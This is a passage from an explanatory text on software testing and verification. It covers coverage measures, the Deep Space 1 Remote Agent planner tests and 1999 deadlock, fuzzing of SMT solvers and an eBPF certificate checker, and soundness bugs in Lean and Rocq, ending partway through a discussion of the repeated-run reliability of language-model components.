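Aviation regulators nevertheless rely on MC/DC. Developers of airborne software usually follow DO-178B or its successor, which require MC/DC for the most critical software. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain that people came to rely on coverage as a sign of how complete testing was partly because nobody had managed to define an objective test measure of software quality. In a survey reported in Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*,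 many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. NASA requires MC/DC for its own safety-critical software, and teams that can't meet the requirement have to request a waiver.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether the tests detect faults, rather than which code they run. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test.

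Suppose the tool makes five mutants of the invented checker, and the tester runs the four MC/DC tests with doses of 10 and 40 mg.

| Change to the checker | Do the four tests notice? | Order that reveals the change |
|---|---|---|
| "B or C" becomes "B and C" | Yes | TTF |
| The interacting-drug condition disappears | Yes | TFT |
| "B or C" becomes "B or C, but not both" | No | TTT |
| "Above 20 mg" becomes "20 mg or more" | No | 20 mg with weak kidneys |
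| The limit becomes 30 mg | No | 21 mg with weak kidneys |

The mutation score is two out of five, although MC/DC coverage is complete. The tester can work out what to add from the surviving mutants, and three more orders bring the score to five out of five.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original code, so no test can detect them. If doses come only in whole milligrams, changing "above 20" to "21 or more" has no effect, and a person may have to work out that this surviving mutant is harmless. The mutation score also depends on which changes the tool makes, and small edits to existing code poorly represent errors such as a missing rule or a misread policy.

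Smith and colleagues suggested doing something similar for planners by injecting the kinds of faults a system is likely to have and comparing how many each test strategy detects. Their own project did not include this measurement.

### Testing a planner for Deep Space 1

The planner was part of Remote Agent, a program that could run the spacecraft without step-by-step commands from Earth. Controllers gave it goals, such as photographing certain asteroids for navigation. The planner turned the goals into a timetable, a component called the executive carried it out, and a third component, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. Nobody could intervene between planning and execution, so a bad plan could endanger the spacecraft.

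The planner could fail by producing an incorrect plan or by producing no plan within its time limit. Smith and colleagues described its inputs with 20 parameters, including the start time, the state of the camera and the time the spacecraft needs to turn. Several had huge or infinite ranges. A test engineer picked a few values for each, either by intuition about where the boundaries lay or by taking a high, a middle and a low value.

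The team generated an all-pairs test set from these values. Failures in this set were hard to diagnose because each test differed from the normal case in several ways. The team therefore added a second set that changed one value at a time from a case known to work. When an all-pairs test failed and shared a value with a failed one-change test, the testers provisionally assumed that the same bug caused both failures. They investigated further only if the all-pairs test still failed after the fix.

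The team needed about six work-weeks in total to run and analyse 289 cases. Running the cases took only about half a day of work. Updating and debugging the tests and tools took three weeks, largely because the planner's inputs kept changing, and reviewing the results took another week and a half. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives a slightly different count of about 269 planner tests, which the team repeated for six software releases.

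#### The oracle

Checking whether the planner had produced a plan in time was trivial. To check whether the plan was correct, the team wrote a program that loaded it into a database and tested it against statements in first-order logic, a formal language for claims about all or some objects of a kind. A typical statement had this form:

*If the plan contains activity A, it also contains an activity B that stands in the time relation R to A.*

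For example, if the plan includes taking a picture of an asteroid, it must also have the camera pointed at that asteroid the whole time the picture is being taken.

Some of the statements were generated automatically from the planner's own model of the spacecraft. They could reveal that the search had ignored the model, but not that the model was wrong. The team therefore wrote a small, separate set of requirements, which spacecraft engineers reviewed in English. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the list could still be incomplete, or that the English could differ from the logic.

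#### What the tests found

The team recorded which bugs it found with the two systematic sets and which it found in other ways, such as through special interface tests or by chance during development.

| Kind of bug | One-change tests | Added by all-pairs tests | Found in other ways | Share found by the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 | 97% |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 | 82% |
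| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 54% |
| Engine | 22 | 5 | 30 | 47% |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 | 67% |

The systematic tests found 88% of the bugs in the first two rows combined, but only about half of the interface and engine bugs. That makes sense, because the testers chose parameters to vary the planning problem, not to strain the software around it. The percentages also include only bugs that somebody eventually found. If 50 more incorrect-plan bugs had remained hidden, the detection rate for that category would have been about 42% instead of 82%.

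All-pairs testing added 25 bugs to the 104 that the simpler tests found. Smith and colleagues inferred that testing triples would add even fewer. The data can't really settle this, because nobody tested triples systematically, and a bug that needed three particular values would be counted only if someone found it by chance.

The team found one such bug by luck while integrating the software, after all-pairs testing had missed it. It depended on the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation window and the duration of the turn towards the first asteroid. The testers could have used an equation relating these three times to work out exactly which values to test, but they had chosen their values without analysing the planner's model in this way.

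#### A late change of plan

The tests concentrated on small variations of two scenarios, one lasting 12 hours and the other six days. That was reasonable as long as the flight resembled them. In March 1999, the Deep Space 1 project told the team to leave the camera on, because of concerns about temperature, and to run the engine for only about 12 hours. The team compressed the six-day scenario into two days, as Nayak, Bernard and colleagues describe in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*.

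The shorter schedule had no slack between activities, so the planner had to undo earlier choices and try others far more often, and it sometimes ran out of time. The tests had also assumed that a turn would take at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour. In 1999, the team filed 22 planner change requests for problems that had emerged outside the formal tests, most of them failures to find a plan in time.

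Smith and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the new scenario exposed new bugs. They write in one place that it did not, and in another that it caused new failures to find a plan. The 22 change requests support the second statement.

It was too late to redo the whole test suite, so the team concentrated on when the planner might have to replan after a fault. The two-day scenario had 172,800 possible times, one for each second. The engineers used boundary testing again, but this time they relied on their knowledge of the planner's model rather than a hunch to identify 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change. They wrote 88 tests at, near and between those times, which revealed two new bugs. They also estimated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of start times, or about 14 minutes in total, and prepared a procedure for that case.

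The planner showed no fault in flight, but Smith and colleagues wrote afterwards that they had "no objective measure of the delivered reliability". They thought the tests had probably left gaps, and couldn't say how large the gaps were.

### The deadlock in May 1999

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999, shortly after 11 am in California. At about 7 am the next day, the controllers noticed that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as planned. The executive was stuck, although the rest of Remote Agent and the spacecraft were healthy. The team collected information and stopped the experiment, which had met about 70% of its objectives.

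Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain the fault. Two tasks in the software ran concurrently and took turns sending each other signals. Each signal raised a counter. Before going to sleep, a task compared the counter with the value it had last seen, to make sure that it had not missed a signal while it was busy. Suppose the counter stands at 7:

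1. The first task looks at the counter, sees 7 as before, and decides to sleep until the next signal.
2. Before it falls asleep, the computer switches to the second task.
3. The second task sends its signal, and the counter rises to 8. No task is asleep yet, so the signal wakes nobody.
4. The first task resumes where it left off. It has already checked the counter, so it goes to sleep.
5. The second task now waits for a signal that the first task will send only after waking up. Both wait forever.

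This is a race condition, because the result depends on which task acts first. When both tasks wait for each other, they are in a deadlock. The programmers had left out the usual remedy, a critical section, which prevents the computer from switching tasks between the check and the sleep.

More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed the error. According to McHale, a trade journalist, the planner's co-developer Nicola Muscettola said the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. Ordinary coverage measures would not have helped much, because tests could run every statement and take every branch in the two tasks without the switch ever happening at the one harmful moment.

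The number of possible orders grows very fast. Two tasks of l steps each can interleave in (2l)!/(l!)<sup>2</sup> ways, or 184,756 ways for ten steps each. A tester usually doesn't control which order occurs. Pecheur concludes in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* that passing a test of a concurrent system doesn't even guarantee that the same scenario will pass next time.

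Bernard and colleagues also found a gap in their strategy. They had chosen the tests to exercise the models of the spacecraft, and assumed that these tests would exercise the underlying engines too. That may be adequate for old code that many projects have used, but some of the executive's code was new.

#### Why the repair stayed on the ground

The team found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon and soon had a patch. The Deep Space 1 project decided not to send the patch, because the team had not tested it enough and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur in a short run. Instead, the team designed a six-hour scenario, tested it overnight and prepared a procedure in case the executive deadlocked again. On Friday, Remote Agent ran the scenario and met the remaining objectives, even though a message lost elsewhere in the software left it with incorrect information about the engine's state.

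Every repair produces a program that differs from the one the team tested, so there can be good reason to fly with a known bug. From January 1999, a board reviewed each proposed change and rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten. It often preferred to keep the tested program and avoid the situations that would trigger the bug.

### Model checking the same code

Two years before the flight, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had used SPIN, a model checker, to find the same kind of error in another part of the executive. A model checker explores every state that a simplified model of a program can reach, including every order in which its tasks can take turns. If it finds a state that violates a requirement, it prints the steps that lead there.

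In April and May 1997, the group translated part of the executive, about 3,000 lines of code, into a 500-line model. It then checked two requirements: that a task releases all its locks before it ends, and that tasks are notified when a condition they depend on stops holding. Havelund and colleagues report that this revealed five errors. Four were concurrency errors, and the fifth merely wasted time by running some code twice. In one of the concurrency errors, a monitoring task checked for new events and found none, then missed an event that arrived after the check but just before the task went to sleep.

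Writing the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one more. A typical run took only 0.5 to 20 seconds and explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states. The developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found these errors.

The 1997 work didn't prevent the deadlock for two reasons. It was meant to evaluate the method, so the group was neither assigned to check the whole executive nor given the resources to do so. The programmers also wrote the faulty code after the check had ended. Nobody seems to have searched new code for the pattern found with SPIN, although that search would have taken much less work than another 12 weeks of modelling.

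After the flight, the group tried to find the bug without help from the Remote Agent team. The group received the source code on a Friday. Some members read it and extracted about 700 suspicious lines, and others modelled these lines without knowing where the suspected error was. By Sunday morning, a model checker had found the deadlock.

This is impressive, but the group already knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997. The weekend's work shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but it is weaker evidence that the tool would have found the bug in the complete program before launch.

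Finding no errors would also have told the group only about the model, because they had simplified the code by judgement and had not proved that the simplification preserved every error. Pecheur explains that the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the system, so modellers have to leave things out.

### Counting the paths through an agent program

When one method of achieving a goal failed, Remote Agent could try another. Many later agent programs work in a similar way, and Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, calculated how this affects testing. In a BDI (belief, desire and intention) program, the programmer writes several alternative plans for each goal, and if one fails, the program tries another. A plan consists of actions and smaller goals, which have plans of their own.

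Without retries, a goal with three plans of one action each can succeed in three ways. With retries, it can also succeed after one failure, in 3 × 2 = 6 ways, or after two, in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, for a total of 15. This effect multiplies through the layers of a larger program. Winikoff and Cranefield examined a fairly small program with 62 actions, two plans for every goal and three layers of goals. It has 128 successful paths without retries and about 6.33 × 10<sup>12</sup> with them.

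An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 × 10<sup>9</sup> paths, and usually far fewer. A program that the carmaker Daimler had used to manage a business process had 57 goals and, without retries, 294,912 successful paths. With retries, the number rose to between 10<sup>12</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>, depending on how many actions each plan contained.

The researchers concluded that testing a whole BDI system is not feasible. Testing the parts separately is of limited help, because a goal may behave differently after a failed plan has already changed the world. The retries that make these programs hard to test also make them robust. In their calculations, the overall goal failed less than 1% of the time even when each action had a 5% chance of failing.

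The conclusion depends heavily on requiring tests to cover every path. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) repeats the analysis for branch coverage and finds that the program with 62 actions needs only 141 tests, which is feasible. Agent programs still needed more tests in three of four comparisons with ordinary programs of the same size that contained a realistic number of error handlers.

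Many of the 6.33 × 10<sup>12</sup> paths probably differ in ways that don't matter, and a tester might be able to use the program's structure to justify skipping most of them. But 141 tests are a bare minimum for a program whose behaviour depends on its history, as Winikoff also argues. The Remote Agent deadlock shows that serious faults can remain even in branches that the tests have already taken.

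For agents built on language models, nobody can even list the paths. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines a path as the sequence of actions and tools that an agent uses, and divides the number of different paths observed by an estimate of how many exist. One way to get the estimate is a formula that ecologists use to judge how many species live in an area. If the tests show d different paths, of which f<sub>1</sub> occur once and f<sub>2</sub> occur twice, the estimated total is

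d + f<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> / (2f<sub>2</sub>).

With 40 paths, of which 20 occur once and 10 occur twice, the estimated total is 40 + 400/20 = 60, so coverage is 67%. Ecologists treat this formula as giving a lower bound on the total, so true coverage may well be lower. The estimate also reflects only the tested situations. If no test included an angry customer, it leaves out the paths that only angry customers provoke. Researchers have proposed other measures for the inside of a neural network, such as neuron coverage, which counts the artificial neurons that the tests activate.

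### What a coverage figure can support

Low coverage is often more informative than high coverage. If the tests reach 70% of the drug-order checker's branches, the hospital knows that the other 30% are untested and can find out which ones they are. Smith and colleagues wanted a coverage measure for planners so that a tester without time to fill every gap could fill the worst ones or tell the project manager which inputs to avoid.

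Coverage of 100% means that the tests reached every item the tester chose to count in that version of the program. It doesn't mean that anyone checked the results properly, since a test suite that runs every line without checking the output also scores 100%. A mutation score is harder to inflate in this way because a mutant counts only if a test detects it.

Higher coverage does not necessarily mean that the tests find more bugs. Smith and colleagues considered ranking test strategies by coverage, but pointed out that this assumes a correlation between coverage and bugs found, which someone would first have to confirm with data from several projects.

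Coverage also doesn't measure how often a component will succeed in use. Of the seven orders that gave the invented checker a perfect mutation score, six involved weak kidneys, an interacting drug or both, and a real ward's orders would not have that mix.

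## Attacking solvers and proof checkers with hostile inputs

Suppose the hospital stops sampling orders and instead asks a solver whether the drug-order checker can ever approve an overdose. An engineer translates the checker's code into logic and adds three conditions: the daily dose is above 20 mg, the kidney value is below 60, and the verdict is "approve". If any order meets all three, the formula is satisfiable and the solver prints that order. If none does, the formula is unsatisfiable, and that answer covers all 1.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> possible orders.

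The hospital then depends on the solver. Solvers and proof checkers are programs too, and they have bugs of their own. People who test these tools usually generate millions of odd inputs, some deliberately hostile, and look for wrong answers, as well as trying a few well-chosen values.

### Why a wrong answer is worse than a crash

If the solver crashes, the engineer knows there is no answer. If it wrongly prints an order, the engineer can enter that order into the drug-order checker and see that the checker blocks it. But if the solver wrongly answers "unsatisfiable", probably nobody notices. The hospital then believes it has a proof that no overdose can get through, and may drop the tests that would have caught an overdose the checker lets through.

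A soundness bug makes a solver or proof checker accept a false conclusion. If someone uses one to get a proof checker to accept a proof of a contradiction, they can then prove any other statement. This doesn't make all earlier proofs wrong, and most of them probably never relied on the faulty code, but the only way to find out which ones did is to check them again with a repaired version.

Donaldson describes a related danger in compilers that verify the programs they translate. Such a compiler may correctly prove that the source code is safe and then silently turn it into faulty machine code, introducing a bug that neither code review nor the proof reveals.

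### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing is automatic testing with a very large number of generated or mutated inputs. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) fuzzed Z3 and cvc5, two leading solvers for formulas about numbers, text and other data. Their campaign followed the usual five steps.

1. Generate a formula. Random characters would fail at the first syntax check, so the tool starts from about 3,700 formulas that triggered bugs in the past. It removes random pieces and fills the gaps with new ones.
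2. Run the formula on both solvers, with a limit of 10 seconds.
3. Judge the result. A crash is a bug. If one solver answers "satisfiable" and the other "unsatisfiable", at least one is wrong. The tool takes the values that the first solver offers and puts them into the formula. If the formula comes out true, the other solver has a soundness bug. If it doesn't, the first solver has supplied an invalid solution.
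4. Shrink the formula. The average one was 4,828 bytes long, which makes it hard to see the cause. A reduction tool deletes a piece and runs the formula again, and keeps the deletion if the bug still appears. It repeats this until it can delete nothing more.
5. Report the bug, but only once. The campaign produced 727 failing formulas, many with the same cause. The researchers grouped crashes by their location in the code and wrong answers by the kind of data involved, then inspected one formula from each group.

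Earlier tools used a language model to write whole formulas, which was slow, and about half of the formulas were invalid. Sun and colleagues instead had GPT-4 read the solvers' documentation once and write small programs that generate valid pieces of formulas. If any of 20 sample pieces failed to parse, GPT-4 received the solvers' error messages and tried again, up to ten times. The testing campaign then ran without the model and produced about ten million formulas.

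The pieces that stay in place also matter. One cvc5 bug appeared only when the formula began with "there exists a number f", although nothing after that mentioned f. The phrase was logically redundant, but it made the solver take a different path through its code. A tester writing formulas by hand would be unlikely to include it.

Fuzzers have bugs too. Donaldson recalls that researchers used Csmith, the generator of random C programs, to test Frama-C, a tool that analyses C code. They found fifty bugs in Frama-C, but Frama-C also exposed bugs in Csmith. Some of the generated programs had behaviour that the C language leaves undefined, which Csmith was supposed to avoid. A tester who blames the target for every disagreement will therefore send developers some false bug reports.

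### Formulas with a known answer

Comparing two solvers reveals nothing when both make the same mistake. Semantic fusion gets around this by building a formula whose answer the tester already knows. The published example, which Donaldson reproduces, starts with two easy formulas:

*x > 0 and x > 1*

*y < 0 and y < 1*

Both are satisfiable, for example with x = 2 and y = −1. They share no variables, so the same values satisfy them together. The tester now introduces a third variable, z = x + y. It follows that x equals z − y, and that y equals z − x. Replacing one x and one y in this way gives

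*x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1.*

This formula looks quite different from the originals, and a solver has to deal with all three variables at once. But the tester knows it is satisfiable, because x = 2, y = −1 and z = 1 still satisfy every constraint: 2 > 0, 1 − (−1) = 2 > 1, 1 − 2 = −1 < 0, and −1 < 1. A solver that answers "unsatisfiable" has a soundness bug, and the tester can prove this without a second solver.

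For unsatisfiable formulas, the tester joins the two with "or" and adds the condition z = x + y. The condition is necessary here because "x > 1 and x < 0" is unsatisfiable, but replacing the second x with z − y gives "x > 1 and z − y < 0", which is true when x = 2, y = 0 and z = −1. Adding z = x + y forces z − y to equal x, so the formula stays unsatisfiable.

Donaldson and his collaborators also used inputs with known answers to test equivalence checkers, which chip companies rely on to approve hardware designs. The group's tool, Equifuzz, writes elaborate designs that do something trivial, such as always producing the same number. Sometimes a checker wrongly reported that a design was not equivalent to its simple version, and its counterexample often revealed the wrong number it had calculated for the design. The group could then turn this false alarm into a false proof by asking the checker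 to prove that the design produced the wrong number, which it often did.

### What fuzzing found in Z3 and cvc5

Sun and colleagues sent 45 reports to the developers, who confirmed 43 bugs and had fixed 40 of them when the study appeared. The other two reports were duplicates.

| Kind of bug reported | Z3 | cvc5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Invalid solution | 4 | 2 | 6 |
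| Soundness | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Fewer than a tenth of the bugs were soundness bugs, which is somewhat reassuring, but crashes are also much easier to detect. Three of the Z3 bugs had been in released versions for more than six years. Most of the others affected only development versions, so fuzzing a solver once and relying on the result for years would miss many bugs. Eleven bugs involved recently added or solver-specific features, which older fuzzers can't test.

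The study also compared the tool with six older fuzzers, including YinYang, which uses semantic fusion. Each ran for 24 hours on the same starting formulas, and none of the older fuzzers found more than three bugs that developers had since fixed. Sun and colleagues infer that these techniques are poor at finding newly introduced bugs.

Another explanation is that developers had already fixed the bugs the older tools could find. Donaldson points out that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends as much on how reliable the target is, including how much fuzzing it has already been through, as on how sophisticated the fuzzer is. A day without findings from one of the older tools would therefore be weak evidence that Z3 is reliable. Even the new tool ran less than half of the lines of either solver in 24 hours, partly because the default settings leave many features switched off.

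### A proof checker for the Linux kernel

Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel, the core of the operating system. A mistake there can compromise the whole machine, so a verifier first checks that each program is safe. The verifier is conservative and rejects some safe programs. For example, a program may write up to 800 bytes into an 800-byte buffer and then use whatever space remains for a second write. Because the verifier doesn't track how the two lengths are related, it calculates that each could be as large as 800 bytes, for a total of 1,600, and rejects the program.

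Researchers proposed a remedy called the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF). The solver cvc5 runs outside the kernel and produces a certificate, which is a proof that the suspected overrun can't happen. A checker inside the kernel then examines the certificate. This design requires trust in the checker but not in the solver. The checker is about 5,000 lines of C and takes certificates from anyone who wants to load a program.

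Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, set out to build a replacement checker with a machine-checked proof of its correctness. They had to specify exactly what each of the checker's rules should do, and in doing so found 13 bugs in the existing checker.

| How the researchers found the bugs | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A rule could not be proved correct | 2 | A rule ignores overflow |
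| Comparing the code with the new specification | 6 | Two kinds of proof step get no check at all |
| Both comparison and fuzzing | 3 | A rule trusts a reference that leads nowhere |
| Fuzzing alone | 2 | A rule reorders parts whose order matters |

The overflow bug was in a rule that, roughly, treats y × a < x × a as equivalent to y < x when a is positive. This equivalence holds for ordinary whole numbers, but signed 8-bit numbers can't exceed 127, so 64 × 2 wraps around to −128. The product is then less than 0 × 2, although 64 is not less than 0. The proof of the rule failed because of such cases, and the repaired rule requires enough bits to hold the product.

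Seven of the 13 bugs could let a false statement through on their own, and one false statement is enough to get an unsafe program past the failed check. Most of the rest were missing checks or memory errors. Two of the missing checks were harmless separately but could have produced a contradiction together, so assessing each bug in isolation would have underestimated the severity of both.

The researchers used AI tools to compare the old code with the new specification and to help write the proofs. They confirmed each bug with a failed proof, a test input or their own reading of the code.

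#### Why ordinary use hid the bugs

The researchers loaded 1,588 compiled eBPF program files, mostly from real projects, into one kernel with the old checker and another with Keel. Each kernel checked 276,604 certificates, and both accepted the same 1,226 files and rejected the same 362. In one group of 361 files, the old checker accepted 7.2% of the proof steps without checking them. This didn't affect the results because the steps came from cvc5 and were presumably correct. The old checker would therefore have passed every test in a suite made from real programs.

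Fuzzing revealed much more. Cai and colleagues started from about 1,700 genuine certificates and changed their terms, steps and references. In four half-hour runs, they gave both checkers about 64 million altered certificates and compared the verdicts step by step. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The proof already covered Keel's logic, so the fuzzing mainly tested the proof's assumptions, such as that the compiled program behaves as the mathematical model of C predicts.

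The old checker received the same certificates, so the experiment also measured how well the fuzzer finds bugs. The fuzzer found five of the 13 bugs and rediscovered the two that the failed proofs had revealed. The study doesn't report that it found the other six. Some of those may have been hard to count as new because the team already knew about them, but if the fuzzer missed all six, it found only about half of the bugs. Even if someone had fuzzed the old checker with this tool and fixed bugs until it reported no more, serious ones could easily have remained.

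### Proofs of falsehood in Rocq and Lean

Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are proof checkers. Each has its own kernel, a small core program that decides whether a proof is valid. The rest of the system may contain bugs as long as the kernel rejects any invalid proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes a case in which a fault in one of Lean's automatic proof-finding tools made it produce an invalid proof, which the kernel rejected.

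A proof of falsehood is the most serious thing a tester can find in a kernel, because the kernel will then accept a proof of any statement. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, guided by researchers, found seven such proofs in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The Lean result shows that one capable attacker, with a particular amount of guidance and effort, failed to break the kernel, which does not establish that the kernel is sound.

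The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), dated 22 July, announced a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had failed to reject a definition containing a variable that was never introduced. An attacker could exploit this only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Lean files can contain programs that run during checking, but a malicious one could already pass off bad proofs as valid by cruder means. The comparator tool, which is recommended for checking proofs from strangers, was not vulnerable.

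Six days later, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reported a worse bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that let the kernel accept a proof of any statement even when the user had followed the recommended method. The cause was an incomplete check on the parameters of certain nested data types. The developers later published a postmortem.

One of the July bugs came to light through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. A disproof of such a famous conjecture is bound to make people suspicious. If the same bug had affected a proof that a hospital's dosing program respects its limits, people would have expected the result, and probably nobody would have checked it further.

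Finding one bug encouraged people to look for others. Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, fixed five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth possible one. Two of the five affected users of comparator. The release also added several checks for situations in which nobody had yet found a bug.

Even that version was unsound. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* records a proof of falsehood that the official kernel accepted in versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0. The kernel was inconsistent in whether it classified a certain type as a logical proposition. Version 4.28.0 is five releases older than 4.33.0, and Lean has a release roughly once a month, so this fault was probably already there when the March search found nothing.

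### Many checkers for the same proofs

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs many Lean proof checkers on the same tests. In November 2026 it listed 36 entries, most written in common programming languages and a few in unusual ones, such as COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. The tests include 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and 30 corner cases that a checker may either accept or reject.

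The ranking sorts checkers first by soundness, measured by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and then by speed. A checker that crashes, runs out of time or lacks a feature counts as having declined the test. This is fair to unfinished programs, but it lets a checker look sound without checking much. The checker written in TeX accepted no invalid proofs, but it gave no verdict on 17 of the 97 invalid proofs and 50 of the 150 valid ones.

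Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepted six. The official kernel, by then at version 4.35.0, made no mistakes, but this result is less impressive because the suite includes faults that the kernel's developers had already repaired. Separately written programs can also fail on the same proof. Six entries, written in Rust, C++, Fortran, Lean and a language called Vow, all accepted the same invalid one. Some of the six look related, judging by their names, but others do not. Running a proof through two of these six would have given no extra protection against that fault.

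Independent checkers helped in July. Nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust, didn't share the bug that Kumar found. But nanoda had an unrelated bug, and according to The Lean Language Reference, Kumar showed that both checkers would accept a single proof that exploited both bugs. Lean's developers therefore advised users to update nanoda as well as Lean.

Using two checkers protects much better against accidents than against attacks. Suppose that an honest mistake triggers the fault in each checker once in a million proofs. If the faults were independent, both checkers would accept a bad proof about once in a trillion proofs, though faults in separately written programs often aren't independent. An attacker who knows both faults can put both triggers into one proof and succeed on the first attempt. A second checker still helps, because the attacker has to find another bug before the developers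 do.

#### Turning escaped bugs into tests

The invalid proof that version 4.33.0 accepted is now a permanent test in the Lean Kernel Arena. In the November round, none of the 36 entries accepted it, although three gave no verdict. Anyone writing a new checker can download the suite and find out within minutes whether the checker repeats old mistakes. The organisers particularly ask for more invalid proofs.

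Donaldson describes the same practice for graphics drivers, which must pass a standard set of tests before they count as conforming to Vulkan, a widely used graphics standard. Whenever his group's fuzzer found a bug in a driver that had passed, it showed a gap in the standard tests. At Google, the team used software to automatically reduce each failing program to a short, readable example and package it as a new test, which every later driver had to pass. The new tests therefore addressed a fault in every company's driver, rather than only in the one that a bug report would cover.

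A regression test protects only against the input that somebody found. The Lean proof depended on two separate weaknesses in the kernel, and the developers repaired both. If they had repaired only one, the test would have passed, but someone could still have exploited the other in a different way. The arena contains a second test that triggers one of the two weaknesses in a different way. After an escape, testers should add the original input to the suite and look for other inputs that could trigger the same weakness.

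### How much do these bugs matter?

Donaldson, who has spent years finding such bugs, accepts that there is a strong case for treating verification tools as critical software, since a defect in one can undermine the guarantees it is supposed to provide. But he says in a footnote that he is "not fully sold" on how dangerous the bugs are in practice, and that researchers debated the question at a recent seminar.

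He has good reason for his doubt. A solver's wrong "unsatisfiable" causes harm only if the engineer's program contains a fault and the solver's bug hides it. Suppose that one program in 20 has a serious fault and the solver misses one such fault in a million. A false proof would then turn up once in 20 million programs. Errors in the specification are far more common, as the audit of ProofNet showed. A hospital with honest engineers and a limited budget should probably spend most of that budget checking the specification.

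Recovering from a soundness bug can also be quick, because users can recheck their proofs once the checker is repaired. In the Lean Kernel Arena, the official checker takes about 34 minutes of computing time to check mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the fastest entry takes about one minute. This works only if users have kept the proofs and can withdraw anything they released relying on a bad one, which is harder for a chip that is already in a million devices.

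The argument for relaxing fails when the person who supplies the input gains from a wrong verdict. The odds of one in 20 million apply only if bugs and faults coincide by chance, but someone who wants to load a malicious program into Linux will search for a certificate that the checker wrongly accepts, and needs only one. Automated search can have a similar effect without malice. A program that generates proofs until the checker accepts one in effect fuzzes the checker, and if the statement is false, any proof it finds must exploit a bug.

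In the illustration, the hospital's precautions should therefore depend on where the proof comes from. If its own engineer writes the formula, it may be enough to run two solvers and have a separate checker examine the proof. If a vendor supplies the proof, the hospital should run the checker in a process that the vendor's code can't reach, use at least two up-to-date checkers, treat a timeout as a failure, and repeat the check whenever any of them receives a soundness fix.

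## Testing components that learned their behaviour

In the illustration so far, a person wrote every line of the drug-order checker. The hospital now considers replacing it with a language model that reads orders as doctors type them, such as "40 mg every morning, kidney value 52, no other drugs", and replies "block" or "approve". The model could handle abbreviations and spelling mistakes that would stop the older program, but it is harder to test because nobody wrote the rule it follows.

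When the rule-based checker wrongly approves 21 mg, a programmer can correct the line that contains the limit, but a learned component has no such line. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. If it labels a cat as a dog, the developer can only train it again, perhaps on more pictures of cats. With a language model, the hospital can also reword the instructions.

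Either change may make previously correct answers wrong, so testers have to rerun the whole suite after every repair. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retested its new model against jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training) from earlier rounds of testing.

Wiesbrock argues that one failed test doesn't show that a network is defective, because every network makes some mistakes and only statistics over many tests can show whether it makes too many. That is reasonable for a network that classifies pictures of pets. But if the drug-order model approves a dose ten times the limit even once, that is enough reason to keep it off the ward, however well it performs on average.

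Because of the randomness in a language model's choice of words, the same order can also get "block" on Monday and "approve" on Tuesday.

### Running the same test many times

If a model gives the right verdict on 98% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of ten right verdicts in a row is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82%. Researchers write pass<sup>k</sup> for the probability that k runs all succeed, and pass@k for the probability that at least one of them does. With independent runs and a success rate of p, these are

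pass<sup>k</sup> = p<sup>k</sup> and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

Counting a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds suits a mathematician who can run an AI prover twenty times and let a proof checker pick out the valid proof. A hospital has no such checker for a verdict on a patient, so it needs to know how often every attempt succeeds. The difference can be large. In *SWE Atlas*, a 2026 collection of programming tasks, many models' scores fell by a factor of two to three when a task counted only if the model solved it in all three attempts instead of at least one.

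*ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives the same formula for independent runs but warns that real results often deviate from it. All runs of a test share the same model, wording and difficulty, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Two invented drug-order models, each right on 98% of runs, show why this matters.

| | Every order fails on 2% of runs | 2% of orders fail on every run |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one run | 98% | 98% |
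| Right on ten runs in a row | 82% | 98% |
| Right by majority vote of three runs | 99.9% | 98% |
| Patients with at least one wrong verdict, if each has the same order on ten days | 18% | 2% |

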